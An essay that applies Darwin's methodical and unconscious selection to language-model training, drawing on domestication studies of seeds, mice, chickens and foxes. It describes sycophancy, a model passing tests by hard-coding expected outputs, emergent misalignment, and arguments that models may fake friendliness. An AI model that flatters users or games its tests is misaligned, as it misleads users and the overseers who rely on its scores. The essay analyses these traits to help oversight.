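# Conscious and unconscious selection in AI training: finding the traits that nobody asked for

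## Darwin's distinction and what it means for training a model

Unconscious selection is Charles Darwin's term for the change people cause in a breed by keeping the animals they like best, without planning to change the breed. He contrasted it with methodical selection, in which a breeder works toward a standard chosen in advance. Both terms come from the study of domestic animals and plants, but they also apply to training a language model, a program that produces text. Developers train the model toward an objective, which is whatever they wrote down to optimise, such as a loss, a reward or a grading rubric. The objective covers some traits of the model's behaviour, which might include giving correct answers, but the finished model also has traits that the objective doesn't cover. It may flatter its users, pad its answers or find a way round a badly written test. An overseer, meaning anyone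 who has to judge whether the model is fit for use, needs to know how these traits arose, because the remedy for one origin can be useless against another.

### Methodical, unconscious and natural selection

Darwin set out the scheme in chapter XX of *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868). Breeders had written about selection since the eighteenth century, but the division into methodical and unconscious selection was Darwin's own, as Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026) point out in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance*. Darwin began to work it out in the 1840s.

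In what Darwin called methodical selection, a breeder "systematically endeavours to modify a breed according to some predetermined standard". In unconscious selection, people preserve the animals they value most and destroy the others "without any thought of altering the breed". In natural selection, the individuals that best fit their conditions survive and leave young, whatever people prefer. Darwin thought natural selection acted on domestic animals too, "independently of, and even in opposition to, the will of man". For example, fanciers of the tumbler pigeon wanted the shortest possible beak, but many of their most promising chicks died because they could not break out of the egg.

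Darwin drew no sharp line between the two kinds of human selection. He wrote that unconscious selection "graduates into methodical", and only the extreme cases are clearly distinct. Someone who owns a fine dog will usually breed from it and hope for puppies like it, but Darwin would call this methodical only if the owner had a settled purpose of improving the breed. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (Wasserman, 2025) quotes at length another of his examples, the fantail pigeon, from *On the Origin of Species*. The man who first selected a bird with a slightly larger tail did so deliberately, but he "never dreamed" what its descendants would become. Most of what matters for AI training is similar, in that people choose each step deliberately without knowing where the steps will lead.

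Some of Darwin's readers objected that "unconscious selection" was a contradiction in terms. In a footnote he referred them to the biologist Thomas Huxley, who had remarked that wind selects unconsciously when it heaps up a dune, because it sifts grains of equal size out of the gravel. The reply is neat but stretches the term, because Darwin's definition requires people with preferences, which wind lacks.

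### By-products are a different matter

Modern encyclopedia entries often define unconscious selection differently, as the evolution of traits that are a by-product of natural selection or of selection on other traits. Darwin defined it by what the person choosing had in mind. He treated by-products, which depend on how the organism is put together, under a separate heading, correlation, at the end of chapter XX and again in chapter XXV. Under correlated variation, when one part of an organism varies, certain other parts vary with it. For example, gardeners had chosen their stocks (a scented garden flower) only for the beauty of the blooms, yet the varieties came to differ in the colour of their seeds. Nobody had selected for seed colour, knowingly or otherwise, and it would still have changed however methodically the gardeners chose the blooms.

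Whether the people choosing intended a change is therefore a separate question from whether they favoured the changed trait itself or something tied to it. The encyclopedia definition treats the two as one question, which is partly understandable given one of Darwin's own examples. He attributed the changed look of the English racehorse largely to unconscious selection, since owners had wanted the finest horses and never aimed at that appearance. Some of the appearance presumably came along with speed. Darwin's definition allows a trait to change because it is tied to a favoured one, but doesn't require this.

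The word has taken on other meanings as well. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues themselves shift to the by-product reading when they explain the term. Archaeologists use it for slow domestication that no one planned, and *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift among scholars over the past decade toward "unconscious and protracted" models of how crops and livestock began. In some of those models, it is hard to find a person choosing anything. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020) keeps to Darwin's sense. In its account, both of Darwin's kinds of human selection involve someone who lets prized individuals reproduce at the expense of others, and they differ only in whether that person aims to change later generations. By this test, the house mouse fits neither kind,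 because it changed by living near people who never picked one mouse over another. Bread and beer yeasts don't fit either, at least for the thousands of years in which bakers and brewers did not know that yeasts existed.

The difference affects how developers can correct an unwanted trait. Suppose a model flatters. If the people who graded its answers liked flattery, the developers can retrain the graders or change the instructions. But if the graders cared only about warmth, and the warm answers happened to be the flattering ones, telling them to ignore flattery would achieve little because they already do. The developers would have to find or write answers that are warm and candid, so that the graders can reward warmth without also rewarding flattery.

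### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given a prompt, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, which researchers call the policy.

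In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and score each prediction with a loss, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With *p* = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and with *p* = 0.01 it is about 4.6. The software then calculates how a slight change to each parameter would have affected the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. This is called gradient descent, and pretraining consists of many such steps. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including text that is rude or false.

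Next, developers fine-tune the model on examples. People write or pick good responses to sample prompts, and the same process of measuring the loss and adjusting the model in small steps makes similar responses more probable.

Judging answers is quicker than writing them, so developers also collect comparisons. A rater sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better. From many such marks the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response *y* a score *r*(*y*). In the usual set-up the scores have to predict the raters' choices through the formula

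P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to choose either. If A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so anything that influenced their choices can affect the score, whether or not it was in their instructions.

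In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training adjusts its weights according to their scores. Suppose it produces four answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them 2, 5, 5 and 8. A common type of update makes the answer that scored 8 more probable and the answer that scored 2 less probable. It doesn't push the other two in either direction, because their scores equal the average. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. The selection pressure, λ, is how strongly training pushes the policy toward high-reward responses. Developers commonly limit it by penalizing the policy for moving too far from the base policy, the model as it was before that stage of training.

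Throughout training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. Developers test them, continue training from some, abandon others and eventually release one.

### The breeder, the standard and the herd

Selection happens at two levels. Within a run of reinforcement learning, training makes some responses more probable at the expense of others. Developers also compare whole models from different runs and checkpoints and choose the ones they prefer.

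| In breeding | Within a reinforcement learning run | Among checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| The herd | Responses that the model generates to a prompt | Saved copies of the model |
| The breeder | Raters, and the reward model or automatic check that stands in for them | Developers who decide which copy to keep |
| The standard | The objective: reward, rubric, instructions to raters | Test scores and release criteria |
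| The breed | The policy | The line of models that a company continues |

The comparison with selection fits pretraining and fine-tuning on examples less well. The text is already given, so there are no competing responses to choose from. Someone made the selection earlier, when deciding which documents and sample answers to include.

Darwin's distinction has to be applied to a model trait by trait. Developers always mean to change the model, so if any intention to change the breed made selection methodical, all training would be methodical. Selection of a trait is methodical when the developers wrote that trait into the objective and reward it, and unconscious when raters or developers reward it by their choices but no one set out to make the model that way. This extends Darwin, who spoke of breeds as wholes, but his fantail example suggests the same approach, because the fancier meant to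 breed pigeons with somewhat larger tails and did not mean to make a fantail.

A rater is much like the owner of the fine dog. They may know that their ratings will train a model, but they are deciding only which of two answers is better. The border between unconscious and methodical selection is soft in training too. When a developer notices that raters like bulleted lists, approves, and adds a line about lists to the rubric, unconscious selection has become methodical.

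### Five routes to an unnamed trait

An unnamed trait can grow in a model, or turn up in it, by at least five routes.

1. Evaluators prefer it in practice, though nobody wrote it down. This is Darwin's unconscious selection. Flattery is the usual example. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, hold that developers often reinforced models for flattering the user, and that the models ended up with something like a basic impulse to do so. They make the claim in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It is a plausible diagnosis, but they support it with the behaviour of finished models and give no measurements of what raters chose.

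2. It varies together with something that evaluators prefer. Suppose an automatic check rewards code that passes its tests and takes no notice of comments. If the model's working programs also tend to be the heavily commented ones, perhaps because careful programmers wrote both into the pretraining text, comments will multiply. How far they multiply depends on how comments covary with reward. Philosophers would call this selection *of* comments and selection *for* working code.

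3. The training environment favours it, whatever the overseer wants. Say a programming task comes with tests for twelve inputs, and the model writes a function that simply looks up the twelve expected outputs. The function passes and earns full reward. No rater liked the trick and the developers would have forbidden it had they thought of it. This is the nearest thing in training to natural selection on a farm, and the house mouse is a fair parallel, since people built the granary and the granary suited the mouse.

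4. Learning on one task changes behaviour on others, because the same parameters serve both. The best-known case goes by the name of emergent misalignment: researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and its answers to quite unrelated questions become hostile or deceptive. No response to those other questions took part in the training.

5. It arose by chance, or the model had it from the start. Two runs from the same base policy, with the examples in a different order, can end with different pet phrases. A model that used British spelling before reinforcement learning may well use it afterwards. Neither is selection at the stage under study.

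Biologists would distinguish the second and fourth routes less sharply than this section does. One gene often affects several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy, and this is a leading explanation whenever traits vary together. When Dmitri Belyaev's team bred silver foxes for tameness alone and got many other changes too, it was hard to say more than that the traits were linked. In a model, the two routes can be distinguished. The surplus comments appeared in responses that were selected over others, so an overseer could have found them by reading the high-scoring responses. The hostile answers appeared nowhere in the training data, so an overseer could have found them only by asking the model questions from outside the training task.

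Chance is easy to underrate because people can always come up with an explanation based on selection. Wasserman discusses work by the plant biologist Daniel Chitwood on the outlines of famous violins, which experts do not think affect the sound much. Most of the instruments fell into four clusters, and Chitwood suggested that masters passed the quirks of their workshops to apprentices, much as neutral genes drift in a small population. Wasserman adds that customers may have liked certain outlines. Either chance or customer preference could explain the clusters. Similarly, either chance or selection could explain a chatbot's pet phrase, and an overseer who has looked only at the finished model has no grounds for preferring one explanation.

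A trait can also have several causes at once. A model may flatter users partly because raters enjoyed flattery, partly because flattery tends to accompany politeness, and partly because the pretraining text contains a vast amount of ingratiating prose. The encyclopedia sense of "unconscious selection" would cover the first two causes without distinguishing them.

### Breeding or evolution?

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether breeding is the right comparison for training. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare it to evolution. They write in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that the developers' role is "that of natural selection", not that of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles.

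They argue, roughly, that an optimiser that works on outward behaviour does not directly control the reasons behind it. Many inner mechanisms would produce the same good behaviour in training, and the optimiser tends to find whichever is easiest to reach. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, with no notion of winter or descendants. Humans evolved a taste for sugar when sweet food was nourishing, and kept it after they invented confectionery. A chatbot's training data is ambiguous in the same way, because it fits "do what helps the person" and "do what makes the person say it helped" equally well, and the two lead to different behaviour when conditions change.

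People who compare training to breeding reply that developers choose a model's environment and goal by picking the text, tasks and rewards, whereas nobody chose either for evolution. They argue that dogs should be judged by how well they live and work with people, because people bred them for that, and not by how well they maximise their genetic fitness in general. By that measure, most breeds have turned out well and seldom attack anyone unprovoked. On the same view, human learning is a poor model for this part of training because a brain's basic rewards are fixed and some of them reinforce bullying and cheating, which a developer can decline to reward.

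The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a related case in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), drawing on a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich. That paper responds to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that competition between companies and between armies already subjects AI systems to natural selection and will make them selfish. Boudry grants that AI meets the three standard conditions for evolution by selection: systems vary, later versions inherit from earlier ones, and some do better than others. But dogs meet these conditions too, and he thinks the important question is who controls reproduction. Humans decide which models to build and release, and they mostly want AI to be friendly, so he considers it still domesticated. He argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. He concedes that domesticated animals keep many wild traits (cattle still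 kick, for example), and that letting superintelligent systems compete in a truly Darwinian contest would be dangerous.

Boudry contrasts the methodical selection of breeders with "nature's unconscious selection", but in the passage he goes on to quote, Darwin refers to *man's* "methodical and unconscious means of selection". This slip matters because if humans also select unconsciously, their control over which models survive is less reassuring. It doesn't give them control over which traits those models have. Boudry counts consumers among the humans who do the selecting, and a consumer who switches to a chatbot that is more fun to talk to is a clear case of unconscious selection. Nobody in this example wants a selfish machine, and Boudry may well be right that such choices won't produce one, but they could easily produce a flattering one.

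The choice of analogy also doesn't settle the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. Their core argument is that selecting for behaviour does not determine the inner mechanism, and this is as true of breeding as it is of natural selection. Darwin makes the same point in the passage that Boudry quotes: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Those who favour the breeding analogy are right that developers have a degree of control that evolution never had. How much that control helps depends on whether developers notice what they are rewarding, which has to be examined in particular training runs. Getting from odd, unnamed traits to human extinction requires further premises about how powerful and independent future systems will be, and neither analogy provides them.

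Both comparisons fail at some of the same points, most plainly because gradient descent adjusts one set of weights and doesn't breed or cull a population of rival models. A reader could fairly doubt that this counts as selection, and for pretraining the doubt seems right. Reinforcement learning is different, because the model's responses vary and the better-scoring ones become more probable. Its closest precedent is B. F. Skinner's account of learning in a single animal, which Wasserman compares with Darwin's account of selection. In Skinner's account, behaviour varies by accident and is selected by its consequences. For example, a cat in a puzzle box tries many things, and the action that opens the door becomes more frequent.

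The other major difference is that training is directed. Mutations occur without regard to what would be useful, so a breeder has to wait for a good one, while a gradient step moves every parameter at once toward a lower loss or a higher reward. People disagree about whether this is an advantage. Those who favour the breeding comparison think it is, because targeted steps ought to remove unwanted behaviour faster than a breeder waiting for a gentler litter could, and because a trained model can represent an idea like "what my developers want", which no dog's genome contains. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, see a disadvantage. They argue that natural selection had to fit the instructions for a human being into a genome of about 750 megabytes, so it favoured simple solutions, and building people who really cared about their friends was simpler than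 encoding a complete guide to faking it. Gradient descent has room for such a guide. They add that a model can predict what friendly people say without being friendly, and those who favour the breeding comparison accept a version of this, since they agree that having a concept does not guarantee acting on it. Neither side offers an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement is about whether training a model is more like evolution or like learning within a lifetime. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to drawing lessons about AI capabilities from human evolution, because animals lose everything they learned when they die and pass on only a slight shift in the balance of traits, whereas a trained model keeps what it has learned. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that evolution shaped the brain's architecture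 and its rules of learning, while gradient descent is itself a rule of learning, which people apply to an architecture they have chosen. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to what a model picks up from its prompt. *Genes did misalignment first* reports that Oly Sourbut has worked out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent give the same output from the same input. This result is useful, but it leaves open whether a given training run meets those conditions.

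Both the directed weight updates and the random sampling of responses matter when tracing an unnamed trait. Each update is directed, but it changes parameters that serve many tasks, so it can also change behaviour that no one was scoring. The responses are still sampled at random, so if the base policy almost never produces a certain trick, reinforcement learning may go a long time without rewarding it, just as a pigeon fancier had to wait for the first bird with a few extra tail feathers.

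## How biologists detect selection that nobody intended

People leave no record of a choice they don't know they are making. Darwin conceded that direct proof of unconscious selection is hard to find, though he thought there was abundant indirect evidence. A biologist usually starts from the finished breed, as an overseer starts from the finished model, and has to rule out other explanations for an odd trait. Soil or feed might have caused it, it might have arisen by chance, the founding animals might already have had it, or somebody might have chosen it on purpose. Biologists use four main comparisons to tell these explanations apart, and each has a counterpart in model training.

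### Valued and unvalued parts

Darwin grew many varieties of the same plant side by side and compared them organ by organ. Cabbages differed greatly in their leaves and stems, which people eat, and very little in their flowers, pods and seeds. Seven kinds of radish had roots of very different shapes and colours, but he found no difference in their leaves, flowers or seeds. In beans, where people eat the seed, the seed differed most. Toker's bean was two and a half times as long and as broad as the horse-bean, although only one of the twelve varieties he grew looked much different as a plant.

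The plants shared soil and weather, so growing conditions cannot explain the pattern. A general tendency to vary cannot explain it either, because it would have affected every organ. Darwin also considered whether people had happened to choose, for each crop, a species whose useful part was unusually variable. He rejected this because people first grew each plant for a use it already had, and the varieties came later, often much later. The remaining explanation is the growers' preferences. The comparison doesn't show whether the growers had a standard in mind, and Darwin credited both methodical and unconscious selection. He also admitted that comparing the amount of difference in a leaf with the amount in a seed is imprecise.

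Some plants were exceptions because they also differed in parts that nobody had selected. Gardeners chose lettuces only for their leaves, but the seeds came to differ too, as they did in the stocks. Some plum varieties have nearly identical fruit but very different stones. To see how far parts vary together, Darwin made four lists of the varieties that differed most from the others: one for foliage and manner of growth, one for flowers, one for seed capsules and one for ripe seeds. The same varieties often appeared on two, three or all four lists.

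Some overlap between the lists would occur by chance. If Darwin had grown twenty varieties and put five on each list, any two lists would share 1.25 names on average even if the organs varied independently. He gave no counts, so nobody can say how far his overlap exceeded chance, but the idea is sound, and a statistician would now use a rank correlation. His lists suggest that a variety can change in a part nobody looks at simply because it has changed a lot elsewhere.

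Archaeologists still argue about whether early farmers bred large seeds on purpose. The question is very hard to answer for wheat or lentils, because farmers harvest the seed itself and had an obvious reason to favour large ones. *Unconscious selection drove seed enlargement in vegetable crops* (Kluyver, Jones and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by studying vegetables that people grow for a root, leaf or tuber. It compares the seeds of landraces, the traditional local varieties that modern breeders have not reworked, with those of their closest wild relatives. Farmers grow four of the seven vegetables (beet, carrot, lettuce and parsnip) from seed. They propagate the other three (potato, cassava and sweet potato) from tubers or cuttings and rarely if ever sow their seeds.

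In all seven crops, the average landrace seed was heavier than the wild one. The increase ranged from 20% to two and a half times. The difference was not statistically significant on its own for beet or parsnip. But if domestication had no effect on seed weight, each crop's landrace seeds would be equally likely to be heavier or lighter than the wild ones, and the probability of all seven being heavier would be (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. Nearly all the seeds came from plants that curators had regrown under common conditions, so differences in soil or climate don't account for the result. Mislabelled samples don't account for it either, because escaped crops labelled as wild would have made the gap look smaller than it is.

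This rules out the explanation that farmers bred these crops for a bigger seed harvest. Carrots in Europe and lettuces in Egypt may once have been seed crops, but Kluyver and colleagues consider that a negligible part of their history. Farmers might still have preferred large carrot and lettuce seeds because they were easier to sow or looked healthier. That can't explain the potato, which is planted as tubers, so two other explanations remain. Larger plants may bear larger seeds, and potato plants with heavier seeds do tend to yield more tubers. Or natural selection may act in the field. Occasionally a potato seedling comes up by itself, competes with neighbours growing from well-stocked tubers, and survives to join the crop. A large seed germinates sooner and gives the seedling a better start.

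Kluyver and colleagues call both of these unconscious selection, in the broad modern sense that includes correlated variation (the larger plants) and natural selection (the stray seedlings).

They also suggest that unintended effects could account for much of the seed enlargement in cereals and pulses, where the increase ranged from 14% to 15.2 times. This is possible, since the vegetable figures all lie inside that range. But the increases in grain crops were larger overall, so deliberate breeding, or natural selection through the way people harvested and processed grain, may also have contributed. The vegetable figures show that seeds can become larger without anyone breeding for seed, but not how much deliberate breeding contributed in wheat.

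The equivalent in model training is to measure how much training changed the traits named in the objective and how much it changed other traits.

### Replicate lines

Darwin took one of his best animal examples from William Youatt, a writer on livestock. Two breeders, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, each kept sheep descended from the flock of the eighteenth-century breeder Robert Bakewell. For more than fifty years neither man brought in an outside animal, and nobody who knew the flocks suspected otherwise. Yet the two flocks looked like quite different varieties. Darwin saw a similar difference in his own pigeons when he kept two families of the barb breed from different fanciers. He thought that an owner who decides every year which animals live and die will shape the stock to his own taste without meaning to.

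Because the flocks began as one, the difference between them must have arisen after they separated. The breeders' tastes may have caused it, but so may differences in pasture. Genetic drift is another possible cause, since in any small flock some genes become common and others vanish merely because few animals breed. Biologists can't separate taste from drift with only one flock per breeder. They need several lines bred under the same selection and several more under none.

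The biologist Theodore Garland and his colleagues have run such an experiment on mice since the 1990s. They bought 224 mice, let them mate at random for two generations and divided them into eight closed lines of ten breeding pairs. They then picked four of the lines at random for selection, according to *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*. In each family of those lines, the male and female that run furthest on a wheel become parents. In the four control lines, the researchers choose parents without regard to running.

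Each young mouse has a wheel for six days, but only the turns on days five and six count toward selection. *Trade-offs in muscle physiology in selectively bred high runner mice* explains that a mouse's fear of a new object could affect how much it runs on the first days. If the researchers had counted the first day, they would probably have bred partly for boldness without knowing it.

Each line is small, so replication is essential. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* puts the effective size at about 35 per line, meaning that each line loses genetic variety to chance as fast as an idealised population of 35 breeding animals would. Such a line loses 1/(2 × 35), or 1.4%, of its remaining neutral variety in each generation. Over the 68 generations the experiment had run by then, it loses about 62%. The lines will therefore drift apart in many ways that have nothing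 to do with running. If a trait is only drifting, one selected line will exceed one control line half the time, but all four selected lines will exceed all four controls only one time in 70.

Kay, Colbath and colleagues (2022) report in *Mice from lines selectively bred for voluntary exercise are not more resistant* that the selected lines run about three times as far per day as the controls. In two of the four selected lines, a recessive gene variant has also given some mice hind-leg muscles of about half the usual mass, though the researchers never selected on muscle size. This change is harder to interpret. The variant may have spread by drift. Alternatively, small muscles may somehow suit a mouse that runs long distances, and some lines may lack the variant because it was rare among the founders.

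The second possibility is realistic. The twenty mice that start a line carry forty copies of each gene. If a variant makes up 2% of the copies in the founding stock, about 45% of such lines will lack it from the start, because 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45. Finding a trait in only two of the selected lines is therefore weak evidence either for or against selection. Tracking the variant's frequency over the generations would reveal more than counting the lines that have the trait.

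Replicate lines can also show that an expected side effect is absent. Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*, kept mice in long-term breeding pairs and found that those bred for running had neither fewer young nor shorter lives. Kay and colleagues tested whether the runners' muscles would resist injury better. They bruised the calf by dropping a weight on it, and the runners proved no more resistant. After the injury the selected mice ran less, while the controls ran as much as before, which suggests that an ordinary mouse can run further than it usually does. If so, breeders who counted only wheel turns may have bred largely for the motivation to run.

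A developer can copy this design by training several copies of one base policy on the real reward and several on scores that carry no information, with a different random seed for each run.

### An unselected ancestor

Buckley and Burgess could not compare their sheep with Bakewell's originals, but poultry researchers can make a similar comparison because they have kept old strains of meat chicken going without selecting them. In one experiment, researchers at the University of Alberta raised a strain unselected since 1957, another unselected since 1978, and the Ross 308, a commercial breed from 2005. They started with 180 chicks of each, all from parents of the same age, and gave them the same modern feed for 56 days.

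| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 56 days | 905 g | 1,808 g | 4,202 g |
| Feed per gram of weight gained, to 42 days | 2.88 g | 1.90 g | 1.67 g |
| Feed per gram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 | 28.2 g | 17.0 g | 9.4 g |

Farmers improved feed and housing over the same half-century, so without the old strains nobody could tell how much of the growth came from breeding. All the birds in this study were raised the same way, so better care can't explain the differences between them. The comparison is not quite perfect, because the researchers followed feeding recommendations for the Ross 308, and the older strains may have different needs. The 1957 birds also wasted a lot of their feed, which makes them look less efficient than they were.

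Breeders had wanted fast growth, low feed costs and more breast meat, but other traits changed too. In the 1957 strain, the main breast muscle made up the same share of body weight in both sexes, but in the 2005 breed the share was larger in females. Photographs show the older birds standing more upright and the modern ones with their legs further apart. The researchers suspect that selection for efficiency also inadvertently made the birds less wasteful eaters. Heart weight relative to body weight did not detectably differ between the 1957 and 2005 birds.

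Abdominal fat shows why it is useful to have a strain from the middle of the period. For a given body weight, the 1978 birds had more abdominal fat than the 1957 birds. The 2005 birds had less than the 1978 birds, but still somewhat more than the 1957 birds. Comparing only the first and last strains would have shown a slight rise and missed the later fall.

Some of the unplanned changes harmed the birds. Poultry scientists have linked selection for production to skeletal defects, metabolic disorders and altered immune function. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* describes how, as breeders selected for growth and breast meat, the muscles outgrew the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen. The resulting shortage can predispose a bird to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Breeders did not want chickens with strained circulation, but they chose birds by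 weight and meat yield, and such a bird could still score well on both. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, describes a similar mismatch but says that rapid growth does not inevitably cause the circulation to fail.

The comparison can't show whether breeders favoured a changed trait directly or whether it came along with another. It also depends on how closely the control resembles the ancestor. The 1957 strain is a stand-in that researchers in Ottawa built from three commercial types and an experimental strain to represent the chickens of the day. It may also have changed since. At 42 days its birds weighed 586 g, about 45 g less than researchers had recorded in 1959, and either genetic drift or different conditions could explain the difference. Developers have a better control than poultry researchers, because a saved copy of the base policy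 is the trained model's true ancestor, does not change, and can be given the same prompts.

### The founding stock

A trait can look like a product of selection when the founding population already had it. The most famous experiment on unintended change in animals ran into this problem. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) describes how the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the experiment in 1959 and how Lyudmila Trut came to lead it. Belyaev wanted to know whether selecting for tameness also produces the features Darwin had noticed in domestic animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats.

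Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. To test each fox, a person put a hand into its cage and watched how it reacted. The calmest foxes, about 10% of each generation according to *Human Social Evolution*, became parents. Within ten generations, Belyaev had foxes that craved human attention. His team also reported floppy ears, turned-up tails, white patches, changes in the breeding season and, later, shorter and wider faces. Many biologists took this as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that comes with tameness.

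In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) examined where Belyaev's founding foxes came from. The Russian fur industry had begun with foxes from Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred them since the late nineteenth century. In 1928 the promoter Leo Frank supplied 65 pairs. The island's breeders had deliberately selected for white spotting and other unusual coats, and their animals were remarkably friendly. A photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding one. Belyaev correctly described his founders as farm foxes, but he also called his unselected animals "wild controls", which helped spread the story that he had started with wild foxes.

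Lord and colleagues then set three conditions for attributing a trait to selection for tameness. The trait must appear, or rapidly become more common, when the selection begins. It must be significantly more common in the selected population than in the unselected one. Within the selected population, tamer foxes must be more likely to have it. No trait reported from the experiment met all three conditions.

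| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Earliest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Prince Edward Island |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | The experiment itself |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Prince Edward Island |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Prince Edward Island |

Floppy ears were hardly more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones, but white patches were twelve times as common. The Canadian history shows that selection for tameness didn't create the patches. Selection could still have made them more common, which the first condition explicitly allows for.

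Drift is a more serious problem for that idea. Belyaev had only one selected and one unselected population, and his stock had passed through three bottlenecks: the founding of the island farms, the shipment to Russia and his own choice of animals. Lord and colleagues argue that chance alone could produce even large genetic differences between two such populations. Replicate lines like Garland's would have helped a great deal in distinguishing selection from chance. Nobody had shown that the patched foxes were the tamer ones either, and in rats selected for tameness, white spotting and tameness are not inherited together.

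The longer breeding season, which appeared in 16% of the selected foxes, may be only an effect of reduced fear and not a separate trait. Chronic stress suppresses breeding in captive animals, and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. An early report from the experiment describes a fox that grew more fearful with age and stopped breeding early in the season.

Lord and colleagues also raise the possibility that the foxes' appearance influenced their behaviour scores. The scorers could see the foxes' coats and ears, and the experiment was designed to look for exactly those features. If a scorer rated a patched cub slightly more favourably, that would be unconscious selection in Darwin's sense, even though the experiment was supposed to select on behaviour alone. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be hard to rule out after the fact.

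Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, judged the critique an inadequate evaluation of the syndrome, and Trut and colleagues also replied to it. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020), in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, maintained that the syndrome was an attractive hypothesis that needed evidence. Wright and colleagues took a middle position in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*. They accepted some of the points about where the foxes came from, but thought the three conditions were so strict that they excluded features found in nearly all domestic animals. They preferred to define the syndrome by appearance, as the changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour that domestic animals share compared with their wild relatives.

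Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the evidence is weak even on this looser definition, because researchers have often compared domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. For example, researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which are feral descendants of the first domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas.

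The definition that Wright and colleagues prefer may be useful for describing domestic animals, but it is less useful for detecting unintended selection, because animals can share a trait that selection for tameness did not cause. For instance, *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause for the same set of traits.

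Later work has mostly supported Lord and colleagues on the history. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compares the skulls of wild foxes, unselected farm foxes and tame farm foxes. The wild skulls differed more from both farmed groups than the farmed groups did from each other, so much of the change had probably happened before 1959. But the two farmed groups still differed, and the samples were small. Trut herself co-wrote *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), which traces captive breeding to Atlantic Canada in 1896, so the Canadian origin no longer seems to be in dispute.

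Biologists who examine the founders can miss a rare trait. If 1% of the farm foxes had white patches, a random group of 130 would contain no patched fox about 27% of the time, and the first patched cub would have seemed new. A developer who wants to know whether a training stage produced a trait should likewise search for it in a large sample of the base policy's responses, because training can build on a behaviour that appears only once in several hundred answers.

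## Listing the choices that select, and what they favour

Darwin had to infer what growers valued from the plants they left behind. The overseer of a model can instead write down the procedures developers will use to select, before training starts. The inventory should cover every point where one document, response or model is chosen over another: data filters, instructions to raters, reward models, automatic graders, the choice of checkpoint, trials with users and the decision to release. For each point, the overseer records what the developers say it favours and who or what actually decides.

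The number of candidates competing for each place is also worth recording, because a breeder who keeps one animal in ten, as Belyaev did with his foxes, can change a breed faster than one who keeps nine in ten. Where developers add several scores together, the weight of each score is worth recording too.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough detail about how the company updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, to fill in much of an inventory of the choices that select.

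| Point of selection | Who or what decides | What it is meant to favour | What else it might favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for fine-tuning | The people and existing models that write them | Ideal responses to a broad range of prompts | The writers' tone and habits |
| Main reward signals | Graders, with weights that developers set | Correct, helpful and safe answers | Anything that scores well on several signals |
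| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | ChatGPT users | Answers that users find good | Agreement and praise |
| Merging of separate changes | Not stated | Changes that each helped when tested alone | Effects that appear only in combination |
| Offline tests | Scores on fixed sets of questions | Skill at maths, coding and chat | A style that suits the tests |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff | Answers that feel helpful and respectful | The testers' own taste |
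| Safety tests | Pass marks | Resistance to malicious users | Nothing obvious, but harm to ordinary users can slip through |
| Trial with a few users | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | A model that people like using | Agreement and praise again |
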